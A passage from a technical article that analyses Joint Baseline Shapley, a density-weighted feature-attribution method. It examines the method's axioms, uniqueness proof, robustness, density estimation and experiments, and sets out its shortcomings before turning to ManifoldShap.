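| both | 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |

With these uniform baselines, the attributions are (0.185, 0.18). They are not proportional to the conditional attributions (0.26, 0.24), because c·p(x_S) is 0.25 for the first three coalitions and 0.49 for the last.

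The methods also differ in robustness because of the factor p(x_S). Conditional Shapley divides by it, which magnifies the model's behaviour around rare values. In the earlier Gaussian example, adding C to the model's output in a thin band around x2 = 4 raised the conditional value v({2}) by C. Under Joint Baseline Shapley, the same change raises v({2}) by only C·p(0,4), or about 0.00005·C.

Leaving out the division also saves computation, because finding p(x_S) requires adding up the density over every combination of the absent features. Joint Baseline Shapley needs one model output and one density value per coalition, whereas Yeh and colleagues estimate that sampling from the conditional distribution takes 10 to 100 model evaluations.

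### Seven axioms for a value function

Shapley's axioms describe how to divide the payoffs of a given game. Yeh and colleagues state axioms for the earlier step of turning a model and a data distribution into a game. In their formulas below, v_{f,p}(S) is the value of coalition S for model f and density p, and N is the set of all features.

- Linearity: v_{af₁+bf₂, p}(S) = a·v_{f₁,p}(S) + b·v_{f₂,p}(S) for any numbers a and b, and v_{f, ap₁+bp₂}(S) = a·v_{f,p₁}(S) + b·v_{f,p₂}(S) for any a and b that are not negative.
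- Symmetry: if f, p, the explicand and the baseline all treat features i and j interchangeably, then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither.
- Dummy: if neither f nor p varies with feature i, then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S).
- Null: the value of the empty coalition depends only on f(x') and p(x'). If two models and two densities agree at the baseline, v_{f₁,p₁}(∅) = v_{f₂,p₂}(∅).
- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)·p(x) − f(x')·p(x').
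- Set relevance: if f₁ = f₂ and p₁ = p₂ at every input whose features in S have the explicand's values, then v_{f₁,p₁}(S) = v_{f₂,p₂}(S).
- Strong T-robustness, as defined earlier: a density-weighted gap of at most e between two models changes v(S) by at most T·e.

Several of these axioms differ from the familiar ones with the same names. The dummy axiom, for example, applies only when neither the model nor the density depends on the feature, so the 0.24 that the second feature receives from model f does not violate it.

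Linearity in p is a new requirement. If 30% of a dataset comes from one hospital and 70% from another, the value of a coalition for the pooled data must be 30% of its value for the first hospital plus 70% of its value for the second. Conditional Shapley violates this requirement because it gives more weight to the hospital that sees more patients like the explicand. Anyone who prefers that weighting has a reason to reject the axiom, and the theorem doesn't apply without it.

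The null axiom excludes Marginal and Conditional Shapley, whose value for the empty coalition is an average over the whole dataset. The efficiency axiom excludes Baseline Shapley and already contains the product f·p. The axioms therefore assume much of the result, and they are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to it.

Random Joint Baseline Shapley satisfies modified versions of the axioms, in which a distribution of baselines replaces the single baseline. Linearity in p holds only if that distribution stays the same when p changes. Linearity therefore fails when the baselines come from the data, as the squared probabilities in 0.49² + 0.01² illustrate.

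A second theorem shows that if a value function satisfies the axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy, null and efficiency, its Shapley values are linear in f and p, equal for interchangeable features, and zero for features that affect neither f nor p, and they add up to the difference in f·p.

### The uniqueness proof

Yeh and colleagues prove that the value function of Joint Baseline Shapley is the only one that satisfies all seven axioms. The first part of the proof reduces v(S) to two numbers. Let h be the hybrid (x_S, x'_rest), and define a new model and a new density by overwriting the coalition's entries with the explicand's values:

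f*(u) = f(x_S, u_rest) and p*(u) = p(x_S, u_rest)

1. Wherever the coalition's features already have the explicand's values, f* equals f and p* equals p. By set relevance, v_{f,p}(S) = v_{f*,p*}(S).
2. Neither f* nor p* varies with any feature in S. Applying the dummy axiom to these features one at a time gives v_{f*,p*}(S) = v_{f*,p*}(∅).
3. By the null axiom, v_{f*,p*}(∅) depends only on f*(x') and p*(x'), which equal f(h) and p(h).

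The value of the coalition is therefore G(f(h), p(h)) for some function G, which is the same for every coalition. The second part uses linearity to find G. Multiplying the model by a number multiplies its value by that number, so G(a, b) = a·G(1, b). Multiplying the density has the same effect, so G(1, b) = b·G(1, 1). Writing C for G(1, 1) gives

v(S) = C · f(h) · p(h)

and efficiency requires C = 1. The proof uses neither symmetry nor robustness, but the resulting formula has both properties.

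According to a remark on the theorem, efficiency is unnecessary for uniqueness. The appendix states more accurately that, without efficiency, the formula is unique only up to a constant. That constant can be zero, since a value function that gives every coalition zero satisfies the other six axioms. It can also differ between explicands, because no axiom compares one explicand with another. Adding efficiency determines the constant for every explicand.

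A more serious problem is that p* is usually not a probability density. For the full coalition in the two-feature example, p* equals 0.49 at all four inputs, so its values sum to 1.96 instead of 1. If the features can take any real value, the integral of p* is infinite whenever p(x_S) is positive, because p* is constant along every feature in the coalition. The proof therefore requires the axioms to hold for nonnegative functions that do not describe any population.

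Without that assumption the theorem fails for unbounded continuous features. No probability density can be constant along such a feature, so the condition in the dummy axiom never holds and step 2 is unavailable. Consider a value function that gives the empty coalition f(x')·p(x'), the full coalition f(x)·p(x), and every other coalition zero. It satisfies all seven axioms for genuine densities, with T = 1. Yet every feature receives

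φ_i = [f(x)·p(x) − f(x')·p(x')] / n

even if both the model's output and the differences between the explicand and the baseline involve only one feature.

The scaling step has a related difficulty, because twice a probability density is not a probability density. The main text allows any nonnegative weights in the linearity axiom for p, while the appendix requires them to add up to 1, as they do for the two hospitals. With the narrower axiom, the scaling argument gives only

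v(S) = f(h) · [A + B·p(h)]

for constants A and B. Baseline Shapley is the case A = 1 and B = 0. Efficiency then sets A to 0 and B to 1. Robustness also excludes any nonzero A, because p(h) can be arbitrarily small. The narrower axiom is thus enough for the second part of the proof, but the first part still needs functions that are not densities.

Accepting the axioms for such functions is less strange if we think of p as a score for how typical an input is. Multiplying every score by the same number multiplies every attribution by that number and leaves their ranking unchanged. However, the argument from pooled populations supports linearity only for mixtures of real distributions.

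### Why the method is strongly robust

The proof of strong T-robustness takes one line. If two models satisfy |f₁(u) − f₂(u)|·p(u) ≤ e at every input u, they satisfy it at the hybrid h in particular, so

|v_{f₁,p}(S) − v_{f₂,p}(S)| = |f₁(h) − f₂(h)| · p(h) ≤ e

So T = 1 is enough. No smaller value works, because two models that differ by exactly e/p(h) at h reach the limit. The last line of the published proof reverses the bound on T, concluding that T may be at most 1, when the inequality supports any T of at least 1. For random baselines, the difference in v(S) is an average of terms that are each at most e, so T = 1 also works.

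Each attribution can therefore change by up to 2e. For the models f and g, e is 0.01, and each feature's attribution changes by 0.01.

The guarantee applies to attributions in the units of f·p. At a rare explicand, these attributions can be so small that a change of e alters them completely. In the Gaussian example with the band around x2 = 4, the attributions for the explicand (0,4) are (0, 0) before the change and about (0, 0.00005·C) afterwards. This difference is within the limit, but the second feature's share of the total is now 100%. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for attributions rescaled to a fixed total.

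### Estimating the density with a classifier

The method needs the data density p at every hybrid in the calculation. Yeh and colleagues estimate p by training a classifier to tell real rows from masked ones. They make each masked row by taking a row from the data and replacing a random set of its features with their baseline values.

The approach adapts noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, use to estimate a density by comparing data with artificial noise. Let q be the density of the noise. With equal numbers of real and artificial inputs, the ideal classifier assigns the input u a probability of being real equal to

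D(u) = p(u) / [p(u) + q(u)]

Rearranging gives

p(u) = q(u) · D(u) / [1 − D(u)]

The last fraction is the odds that the input is real. If D(u) is 0.8, the odds are 4, so the data are four times as dense as the noise at that point. Converting the odds into a density requires knowing q, and Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise whose density has a known formula. Yeh and colleagues argue that every masked input is equally likely, so they treat q as a constant and use the odds alone as a score proportional to p.

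But q is not constant when different rows produce the same masked input. Masking every feature, for instance, turns every row into the baseline. The two-feature example shows the size of the error if the classifier is perfect and each of the four possible maskings is equally likely:

| Input | Data probability p | Noise probability q | Odds p/q | Odds scaled to a maximum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
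| (0,0), the baseline | 0.49 | 0.6225 | 0.787 | 0.197 |
| (1,0) | 0.01 | 0.1275 | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | 0.1275 | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| (1,1), the explicand | 0.49 | 0.1225 | 4 | 1 |

The baseline and the explicand are equally common in the data, but the explicand's scaled odds are about five times the baseline's. This makes little difference for model f, since its output at the baseline is zero. For a model that always returns 1, Joint Baseline Shapley attributes zero to each feature with the true probabilities and about 0.40 to each with the scaled odds.

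Continuous features cause a different problem. A random masking of n features keeps all of them with probability 1/2^n, so a few of the noise rows are ordinary data. Suppose the baseline values never occur exactly in the data, which is likely if they are averages. The noise density at a real row u is then p(u)/2^n, so the ideal odds are 2^n (4,096 with 12 features) whether the row is common or rare. The ideal odds are zero at inputs with masked features, so a perfect classifier detects masking without measuring density.

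With those odds as weights, every coalition except the full one has a value of zero. The feature that joins last receives all the credit, and each feature is last in 1/n of the orders, so all features get equal attributions. Exact matching leads to a similar result for Conditional Shapley when every value in the explicand is unique. Trained networks are smoother than this ideal classifier and can give intermediate scores to hybrids that resemble real rows, so the weights are useful only if the classifier is not too accurate.

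### When real and masked inputs are easy to tell apart

Gutmann and Hyvärinen anticipated part of this difficulty. They warn that if the noise is very unlike the data, classification may be too easy for the model to learn much about the data's structure. They advise choosing noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as its correlations.

The error can be large even with noise of known density. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this problem a density chasm. A classifier can separate two distributions almost perfectly while its odds poorly estimate their density ratio. They found that this happens when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, exceeds about 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

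One of their tests compared two Gaussian distributions centred at zero, with standard deviations of 0.000001 and 1. The classifier had the correct mathematical form and only one adjustable number, but with 10,000 samples from each distribution, its estimate was still far from the true ratio. Over the range they tested, each multiplication of the sample size reduced the error by only a roughly constant amount.

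Logistic regression shows why this happens. For two Gaussian distributions with means m and −m and variance 1, the true density ratio at u is exp(2m·u), so the correct coefficient is 2m. If every sample from the first lies to the right of every sample from the second, a larger coefficient always fits the labels better, and training pushes it towards infinity. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses this case to explain why classifiers need extremely large samples when two distributions barely overlap. In two dimensions, its classifier produced noticeably inaccurate ratios for Gaussians centred at (0,0) and (3,3).

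Researchers are still working on this problem. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) tests newer estimators on Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every dimension. Each dimension adds 8 nats to the divergence, so it passes the 20-nat mark with three dimensions. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical work by Awaya and colleagues, who found that ratios from classifiers can be severely biased when two distributions overlap poorly or the samples differ in size.

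Rhodes and colleagues reduce the error by creating a chain of intermediate distributions between the data and the noise. They train a classifier to distinguish each neighbouring pair, which is harder because the two distributions are closer together. They then multiply the estimated ratios to get the overall ratio. One way they build the chain is by replacing successive blocks of an input's entries, much as masking does. Yeh and colleagues instead use a single classifier.

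They also clip its output to between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability. The odds then lie between 1/99 and 99, so the largest weight is at most 9,801 times the smallest. Real densities can vary more than that. With 12 independent Gaussian features, for example, about a tenth of data points have less than 1/9,801 of the peak density.

Clipping also prevents any weight from reaching zero. If the largest weight is 1, the smallest is about 0.0001. This hardly matters for a model that outputs probabilities, because an impossible hybrid can add at most about 0.0001 to the value of its coalition. But if a regression model outputs a million at that hybrid, the hybrid adds about 100. Strong T-robustness allows unlimited changes to the model where the true density is zero, so the clipped method does not have this property for any T.

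More generally, let p̂ be the estimate used in place of p. If the models satisfy the density-weighted condition, then

|f₁(h) − f₂(h)| · p̂(h) ≤ e · p̂(h)/p(h)

The constant T is therefore the largest factor by which the estimate exceeds the true density at any hybrid. By the theorem, T = 1 when the density is known. In practice, the protection is limited by the accuracy of the density estimate on rare hybrids, where the classifier has few or no real rows to train on.

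A better estimate does not necessarily bring the attributions closer to the features the model uses. Taufiq and colleagues tested Random Joint Baseline Shapley on 50 Gaussian features, each pair with a correlation of 0.9. The model returned the first feature on about 99.9% of the data and added ten times the second feature elsewhere. They estimated the density with variational autoencoders trained for different lengths of time, and counted how often the first feature had the largest attribution among 500 explicands:

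| Density used | Mean squared error of the density estimate | First feature ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 10 rounds of training | 395.1 | 17.5% |
| Estimate after 50 rounds | 220.0 | 15.0% |
| Estimate after 200 rounds | 63.7 | 10.0% |
| True density | 0 | 13.1% |

Estimation error changed the results somewhat, but even with the true density, the first feature ranked highest for only about one explicand in eight. The low rate must come mostly from the value function, which multiplies f by the density p, so features also get credit for their effect on p.

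### Experiments on simulated and census data

Yeh and colleagues include their method, Joint Baseline Shapley, in the simulation with three independent Gaussian features, the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 and the explicand (3, −3, 10). They divide the third feature's attribution by the average of the other two and treat any result of zero or less as ideal. By this measure, the method does well with as few as 10 data points. With the true density and the baseline (0,0,0), however, the result is about −2, which counts as ideal even though the model does not use the third feature. That feature gets a negative attribution twice the size of either of the others because its value of 10 makes every hybrid that contains it extremely rare.

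Their main test of robustness uses census records with 12 features and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They gave the model a known bias by adding a small effect of sex to the income data. They then altered the model in regions of low estimated density, so that sex had the opposite effect there, while keeping its predictions on real data almost the same. The two models made the same prediction for over 99% of test points. Their predicted probabilities differed by 0.01 on average where the predictions agreed and 0.07 where they disagreed.

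For each method, the researchers averaged the attributions over 100 people and rescaled them so that their absolute values summed to 1. The attribution for sex fell sharply and became negative under Baseline Shapley and its random-baseline version. It fell by more than half under two estimates of Conditional Shapley, but only slightly under both density-weighted methods. Across five runs with different data splits and classifiers, the standard deviation of every Joint Baseline attribution was below 0.01.

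The result fits the theory, but the design favours the density-weighted methods. The same type of density estimate determined both where the researchers altered the model and how much weight each hybrid received, so they altered the model only on inputs that the methods already discounted. A harder test would alter the model where the classifier overestimates the density.

For the surrogate version of Conditional Shapley, the researchers instead altered the surrogate, reasoning that users may not control its training. They did not run the corresponding test for Joint Baseline Shapley, which would alter the density classifier. Their result for conditional sampling is a more direct comparison, because that method uses an estimated density to explain the altered model.

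The experiment is also hard to reproduce exactly because the main text and appendix give inconsistent details. The main text describes a four-layer network, while the appendix describes a two-layer one. They also differ on whether the 100 people have the value 1 or 0 for sex, and whether conditional sampling uses 100 or 10 samples for each coalition.

### Experiments on images

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on high-dimensional data, using 50 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model was ResNet-18, a neural network, which classified 80% of the images correctly. Training the density classifier took about 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate that estimates conditional averages.

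The density classifier was about 40 times faster to train than the surrogate. But calculating the attributions for a single image took around 1,800 seconds with either method or with Baseline Shapley, so the training time saved was less than the time needed to explain two images. The saving would matter more on the full dataset, where the surrogate would take much longer to train.

The researchers then compared the attributions using two tests. The deletion test removes pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records how quickly a quantity falls. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall. The sensitivity-n test removes random sets of pixels and measures how well the sum of their attributions predicts the ranking of the resulting drops, with 1 as a perfect score.

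| Measure | Joint Baseline Shapley | Baseline Shapley | Conditional Shapley, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area for f·p, lower is better | 0.207 | 0.27 | 0.348 |
| Deletion area for f, lower is better | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| Sensitivity-n rank correlation, higher is better | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.119 |

Joint Baseline Shapley had the best result for f·p, the product it explains, and Baseline Shapley had the best result for f. Researchers disagree about whether deletion is a fair test, since it also evaluates the model on incomplete images. The sensitivity-n correlations were low for all three methods, and the published description does not specify whether they use the drop in f or in f·p.

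Joint Baseline Shapley highlighted smaller areas of the images than the other two methods did. For an alligator, it highlighted mainly the head, while the others highlighted the whole animal. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the pixels it highlights contribute both to the prediction and to how typical the image is.

Another possible explanation is a shortcut in the calculation. The researchers estimated the Shapley values from ten random orders of the pixels per image. For Joint Baseline Shapley only, they set v(S) to zero whenever the coalition contained fewer than 80% of the pixels, because an image with many masked pixels has a very low density. The first 80% of pixels in each order therefore received no credit. About 11% of pixels (0.8^10) fall in that part of all ten orders, so they get an attribution of zero regardless of their content.

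The shortcut may also affect the test scores. Sensitivity-n removed between 1% and 20% of the pixels, leaving at least 80%, which are the same coalition sizes that the shortcut keeps. The other two methods averaged over coalitions of every size, including images too heavily masked to recognise. Applying the same cut-off to Baseline Shapley would separate the effect of the density weights from that of ignoring small coalitions, but the published experiments do not include that comparison.

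## What does a density-weighted attribution explain?

Joint Baseline Shapley applies Baseline Shapley to the product f·p, so its attributions add up to f(x)·p(x) − f(x')·p(x') rather than to the difference between the two predictions, f(x) − f(x'). The two totals can have opposite signs. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for an explicand with probability 0.01, and 0.3 for a baseline with probability 0.2. The prediction rises by 0.6, but the attributions add up to 0.009 − 0.06 = −0.051. Someone who took them for an explanation of the prediction would wrongly conclude that the features had lowered it.

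### Credit for changing the density

When a feature joins a coalition, the calculation moves from one input, a, to another, b. The resulting change in f·p splits exactly into two parts:

f(b)·p(b) − f(a)·p(a) = [f(b) − f(a)] · ½[p(a) + p(b)] + [p(b) − p(a)] · ½[f(a) + f(b)]

The part with f(b) − f(a) comes from the change in the model's output, and the part with p(b) − p(a) comes from the change in density. Averaging each part over all orders splits every attribution into a model part and a density part.

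In the example with two binary features that match 98% of the time, the attributions for the model f(x1, x2) = x1 were (0.25, 0.24). The first feature's 0.25 comes entirely from the model part, and the second feature's 0.24 comes entirely from the density part. The second feature gets credit because the explicand (1,1) is much more common than the hybrid (1,0).

Joint Baseline Shapley can give an unused feature a nonzero attribution even when the features are independent, whereas Conditional Shapley does so only when they are correlated. Suppose the two features are independent, the first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is 1 only 10% of the time. For the same model, the explicand (1,1) and the baseline (0,0), Marginal and Conditional Shapley both give (0.5, 0), but Joint Baseline Shapley gives (0.25, −0.20). The second feature, which the model doesn't use, gets a negative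 attribution because its value in the explicand is rare.

Taufiq and colleagues measured how often crediting an unused feature changes the ranking. In their simulation, the unaltered model returns the first of two correlated Gaussian features. Random Joint Baseline Shapley gave the unused second feature the larger attribution at about 20% of 500 points, compared with more than 30% for Conditional Shapley. In a related test, the density-weighted attributions for the unused feature spread further from zero as the correlation rose.

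Taufiq and colleagues also used the COMPAS dataset, which contains real records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. Their classifier relied only on race for inputs that resembled the data, and only on two artificial columns for other inputs. The columns were closely related to race, since each was 1 for about 90% of African American defendants and 0 for everyone else. Random Joint Baseline Shapley ranked an artificial column first more often than race. The same happened with crime data on US communities. They suggest that the density depends on race and on the artificial columns in similar ways, so both get credit. Errors in the estimated density may also have contributed.

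### A model and a density that cancel out

Density weighting can also remove credit from a feature that the model does use. Taufiq and colleagues construct an extreme case with two independent standard Gaussian features and the model

f(x) = exp(x1²/2)

The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels this output, so the product is

f(x)·p(x) = (1/2π)·exp(−x2²/2)

The first feature cancels out of the product of output and density, because as x1 moves away from 0 the output rises by the same factor as the density falls. Both density-weighted methods therefore give zero to x1, the only feature that affects the model's output, and all the credit to x2, which has no effect on it. For the explicand (2,1) and the baseline (0,0), the prediction rises from 1 to about 7.39. Baseline Shapley gives (6.39, 0) and Joint Baseline Shapley gives (0, −0.063).

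Taufiq and colleagues checked this at 500 random points, using the true density. At every point, Random Joint Baseline Shapley ranked the second feature higher, while interventional Shapley values, their reference, ranked the first higher. The density-weighted result follows from the formula, so the check illustrates the argument but adds no evidence about ordinary models.

The reference is also flawed, because the model's average output is infinite. Multiplying exp(x1²/2) by the Gaussian density leaves a constant, whose integral over the real line is infinite. The computed interventional attributions therefore came from finite samples and would not converge as the samples grew. The ranking still holds, because the second feature gets exactly zero with any fixed set of baselines.

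Exact cancellation is not essential, as a slightly weaker model with a finite average shows. Let f(x) = exp(0.45·x1²), whose average output is √10, or about 3.2. For the explicand (2,2) and the baseline (0,0), the first feature raises the prediction from 1 to about 6. The Joint Baseline attributions are about (−0.016, −0.125). The first feature therefore gets a negative attribution even though it causes the whole rise, and the second feature, which the model does not use, gets a negative attribution almost eight times as large in magnitude.

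More generally, if the outputs are positive, a feature that raises the output lowers f·p whenever the density falls by a larger factor than the output rises. This happens easily in classification, because a probability of 0.5 can at most double, while moving from a typical income to a very high one can reduce the density a hundredfold.

### Constants and opposite classes

Adding a constant to a model does not affect its Baseline, Marginal or Conditional Shapley attributions, because the constant cancels in every marginal contribution. Density weights multiply the constant by a different density at each input, so it no longer cancels.

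The earlier example hides this effect because its explicand and baseline are equally common. Suppose instead that

p(0,0) = 0.70, p(1,1) = 0.28 and p(0,1) = p(1,0) = 0.01

and keep the explicand (1,1) and the baseline (0,0). The table gives f·p at each input for three models, followed by the Joint Baseline attributions:

| Model | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
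| always 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | (−0.21, −0.21) |
| f = x1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.28 | (0.145, 0.135) |
| 1 − f | 0.70 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | (−0.355, −0.345) |

For a model that always returns 1, each feature still receives −0.21, although neither affects the output. These numbers are the Shapley attributions of the density, and they add up to 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42. By linearity, adding a constant k to any model adds k times these numbers to its attributions. If a developer codes the two labels as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the attributions for f change from (0.145, 0.135) to (−0.065, −0.075). Both signs change, and the second feature now has the attribution with the larger magnitude. Converting a predicted temperature from Celsius to kelvin would lower each attribution by about 57.

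The same calculation applies to a two-class classifier, where f is the probability of one class and 1 − f is the probability of the other. The attributions for 1 − f are (−0.355, −0.345). If whatever counts for the first class counted equally against the second, as one would expect, they would be (−0.145, −0.135). The difference is again (−0.21, −0.21).

A classifier's predicted probabilities add up to 1 across classes, so a feature's attributions for all the classes add up to its attribution for a model that always outputs 1. Under Baseline, Marginal and Conditional Shapley, that sum is zero. Under density weighting, a feature can have a negative attribution for every class. If a classifier always gives both classes a probability of 0.5, each feature receives −0.105 for each class.

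Weighting by density gives an output of zero a special role. For features with a finite number of values, f(h)·p(h) is the average result of a lottery that returns the model's output at the hybrid h with probability p(h) and zero otherwise. A very rare hybrid therefore has almost the same value as one where the model outputs zero. The meaning of zero depends on what the model outputs. It is an impossible class for a predicted probability, an even chance for log odds, and the freezing point of water for a temperature in Celsius.

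One could replace zero with a more suitable fallback output r:

v(S) = r + [f(h) − r]·p(h)

If r is the model's output at the baseline, a constant model gets zero attributions, and the two classes in the example get attributions of equal size and opposite sign, (0.145, 0.135) and (−0.145, −0.135). The second feature's credit still comes only from the density, and the attributions now sum to [f(x) − f(x')]·p(x).

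This version gives up efficiency and set relevance, two of the axioms that Yeh and colleagues use to derive their method. It also weakens the robustness guarantee, because a change to the model at the baseline now affects other coalitions through r. A density-weighted gap of e can therefore change v(S) by up to e·(1 + 1/p(x')). This bound is about 2.4·e when the baseline has probability 0.70, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

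### Units and categories

A probability density depends on how the analyst records the data. Changing units, such as from metres to centimetres, does little harm because it multiplies every Joint Baseline attribution by the same factor, leaving their signs, ranking and proportions unchanged.

A logarithm does more. If z = T(x) is an invertible way of recoding the data, the new density is

p_z(T(x)) = p(x) / |det T'(x)|

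where T'(x) is the matrix of rates of change of the new features with respect to the old ones, and its determinant measures how much the recoding stretches the space around x. Density falls where the recoding spreads points apart and rises where it brings them together. The natural logarithm changes at a rate of 1/x, so taking the logarithm of one feature multiplies the density by that feature's value. This gives more weight to hybrids with high values.

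Consider a model that outputs 0.5 for an income of $20,000 and 1 for an income of $80,000, and ignores whether a person owns a home. The explicand earns $80,000 and owns a home, and the baseline earns $20,000 and does not. The densities here are invented:

| Features in the coalition | Output | Density per $1,000 | f·p | Density per unit of log income | f·p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
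| income only | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| home only | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| both | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With income in dollars, the attributions for income and home ownership are (−0.00075, −0.00125). With log income, they are (0.165, 0.035). Both signs change, and income goes from the smaller attribution in magnitude to the larger. The people and the predictions are the same in both cases, and Baseline Shapley gives (0.5, 0) either way.

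The difficulty is well known in anomaly detection, where programs often flag low-density inputs as unusual. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how we record it, and show that density-based methods violate this principle even with the exact density. For any continuous distribution with positive density throughout a convex region, they describe a recoding that makes the density uniform. They also show how to construct recodings that change only one dimension of the input but reverse which points have high and low density.

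For Joint Baseline Shapley, an analyst could therefore form the hybrids from the original features but measure their density in the recoded space. If the recoding makes the density constant, every weight is 1 and the result is Baseline Shapley. Such a recoding usually mixes several features, so it is less natural than taking the logarithm of income, but it shows that weighting by density requires choosing a scale on which to measure density.

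Categorical features have probabilities, which have no units, instead of densities, but the choice of categories has a similar effect. Suppose the value 1 of the second feature in the earlier table covers two equally common subcategories that the model treats alike. If the dataset records them separately, p(1,1) = 0.28 splits into 0.14 for each. The attributions for f change from (0.145, 0.135) to (0.075, 0.065), and their ratio changes slightly.

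A ratio of two densities can avoid this dependence. If p is the density of the data and q is the density of a comparison distribution, recoding multiplies both by the same factor at each input, so p/q stays the same. This requires recoding the comparison distribution along with the data. A uniform distribution over income is not uniform over log income, so choosing a new uniform distribution on each scale would make the ratio depend on the scale again.

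The odds that Yeh and colleagues use as weights are such a ratio, p/q, where q is the density of the masked rows. A perfect classifier would therefore give the same odds with income or log income, provided the masked rows are recoded in the same way. But the attributions then explain f·p/q, so they depend on how the analyst makes the masked rows.

In practice, the classifier is a neural network trained on finite data. Yeh and colleagues first standardise each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and later scale the estimated weights to between 0 and 1. These steps remove the effect of changing metres to centimetres, but not the effect of taking a logarithm. Standardised log income is still a nonlinear function of standardised income, so a network may learn different odds from it.

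Another possible comparison distribution is one in which every feature keeps its own distribution but all features are independent. The weight would then be

p(h) / [p_1(h_1) · … · p_n(h_n)]

which measures how much more often the combination occurs than it would by chance. This weight does not change when someone takes the logarithm of a feature. When the features are independent, it always equals 1, so the method becomes Baseline Shapley and gives the correct attributions in the example of Taufiq and colleagues. The cost is robustness. In the Gaussian example where the altered model adds C in a thin band around x2 = 4, the weight at the explicand would be 1, and v({2}) would rise by the full C. When features are dependent, an unused feature can also still receive nearly half the credit.

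### When f·p is the right quantity to explain

Yeh and colleagues do not claim that their method explains f alone, and they argue that earlier discussions of which methods satisfy the axioms may need to be restated for the pair (f, p). The example with exp(x1²/2) is consistent with their version of the dummy axiom because the second feature affects the density. The axiom also allows a zero attribution for a feature whose effects on the model and the density cancel.

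This defence shows that the method is coherent, but users also need to know what the attributions mean. For a classifier f that outputs the true probability of a label y, Yeh and colleagues interpret f·p as the joint density p(y, x). The attributions then explain why the explicand with label y is more or less common than the baseline with that label.

The joint density can also be written as p(y, x) = p(y)·p(x | y), so each attribution is the class's overall share, p(y), multiplied by an attribution for p(x | y), which measures how common the input is within the class. The method therefore explains what makes the explicand a more or less typical member of the class than the baseline.

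In the example with probabilities 0.70 and 0.28, suppose the label always equals the first feature, so that class 1 makes up 29% of the data. Dividing (0.145, 0.135) by 0.29 gives attributions of about (0.50, 0.47), which explain why the explicand (1,1) accounts for 97% of class 1 and the baseline for none of it. For class 0, dividing by 0.71 gives about (−0.50, −0.49), which explains why the baseline accounts for 99% of the class and the explicand for none of it. The two classes have different typical members, so their explanations need not be mirror images. This reading also makes sense of the constant model's attributions, which explain how typical the input is of the whole population.

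Some users do have this question. A radiologist choosing scans for a textbook may want to know what makes one scan a more typical case of pneumonia than another. A fraud analyst may want to find features that belong to a common pattern of fraud and ignore combinations that a classifier labels as fraud but that almost never occur.

A refused loan applicant, by contrast, wants to know why the bank's model refused them. Suppose the model ignores occupation and the applicant has an unusual one. Joint Baseline Shapley may still give occupation a large negative attribution, as it gave −0.20 to the rare but unused feature in the independent example. The applicant could easily mistake this for a reason for the refusal. An auditor checking whether a model uses race could make the same mistake.

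The interpretation also requires the model's outputs to be close to the true probabilities, which they are not if the classifier is overconfident. The probabilities and the density must describe the same population, so a model trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest transactions would need correcting before use with the density of ordinary transactions. If the model predicts prices or log odds, f·p is not a density, and the result depends on a choice of zero and units that has no probabilistic justification.

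Reporting only the model part of each attribution, without the credit for density, removes most of the method's robustness. In the example with features that match 98% of the time, raising the output of f at the rare input (1,0) by 1 raises the first feature's attribution by only 0.005, because the model part rises by 0.125 while the density part falls by 0.12.

### Later work on the value function

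Few later papers discuss density weighting, and Taufiq and colleagues give the most detailed criticism of it. Other researchers still look for the problem in the value function. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, for example, attributes the known faults of SHAP scores entirely to the value functions in earlier methods and, like Yeh and colleagues, lists properties that a value function should have.

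Most definitions make v(S) an average of the model's outputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family whose members differ in the background distribution for the absent features. The product f·p does not belong to this family, because it multiplies a single output by a weight, p(h), that need not equal 1. Dividing by the total weight would turn a weighted sum over many hybrids into an average, but with a single baseline there is only one weight, so dividing would cancel it and give Baseline Shapley again.

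Sarpong and Commey recommend keeping the altered inputs on the data manifold, either by generating realistic replacements or by using the on-manifold Shapley values of Frye and colleagues. In both cases v(S) stays on the scale of the model's output, so adding a constant to that output does not change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey point out that both approaches require an additional model, which the user must also validate.

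## Can the model be evaluated only where there are data?

Density weighting reduces the influence of rare hybrids, but the attributions then explain f·p instead of the prediction. Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which discards every hybrid outside a chosen region of the input space and averages the model's outputs over the rest. The attributions stay on the scale of the model's output, and changes to the model outside the region cannot affect them, but features the model ignores can again receive credit.

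### Restricting the average to a region

Let Z be a region that contains the explicand. The value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

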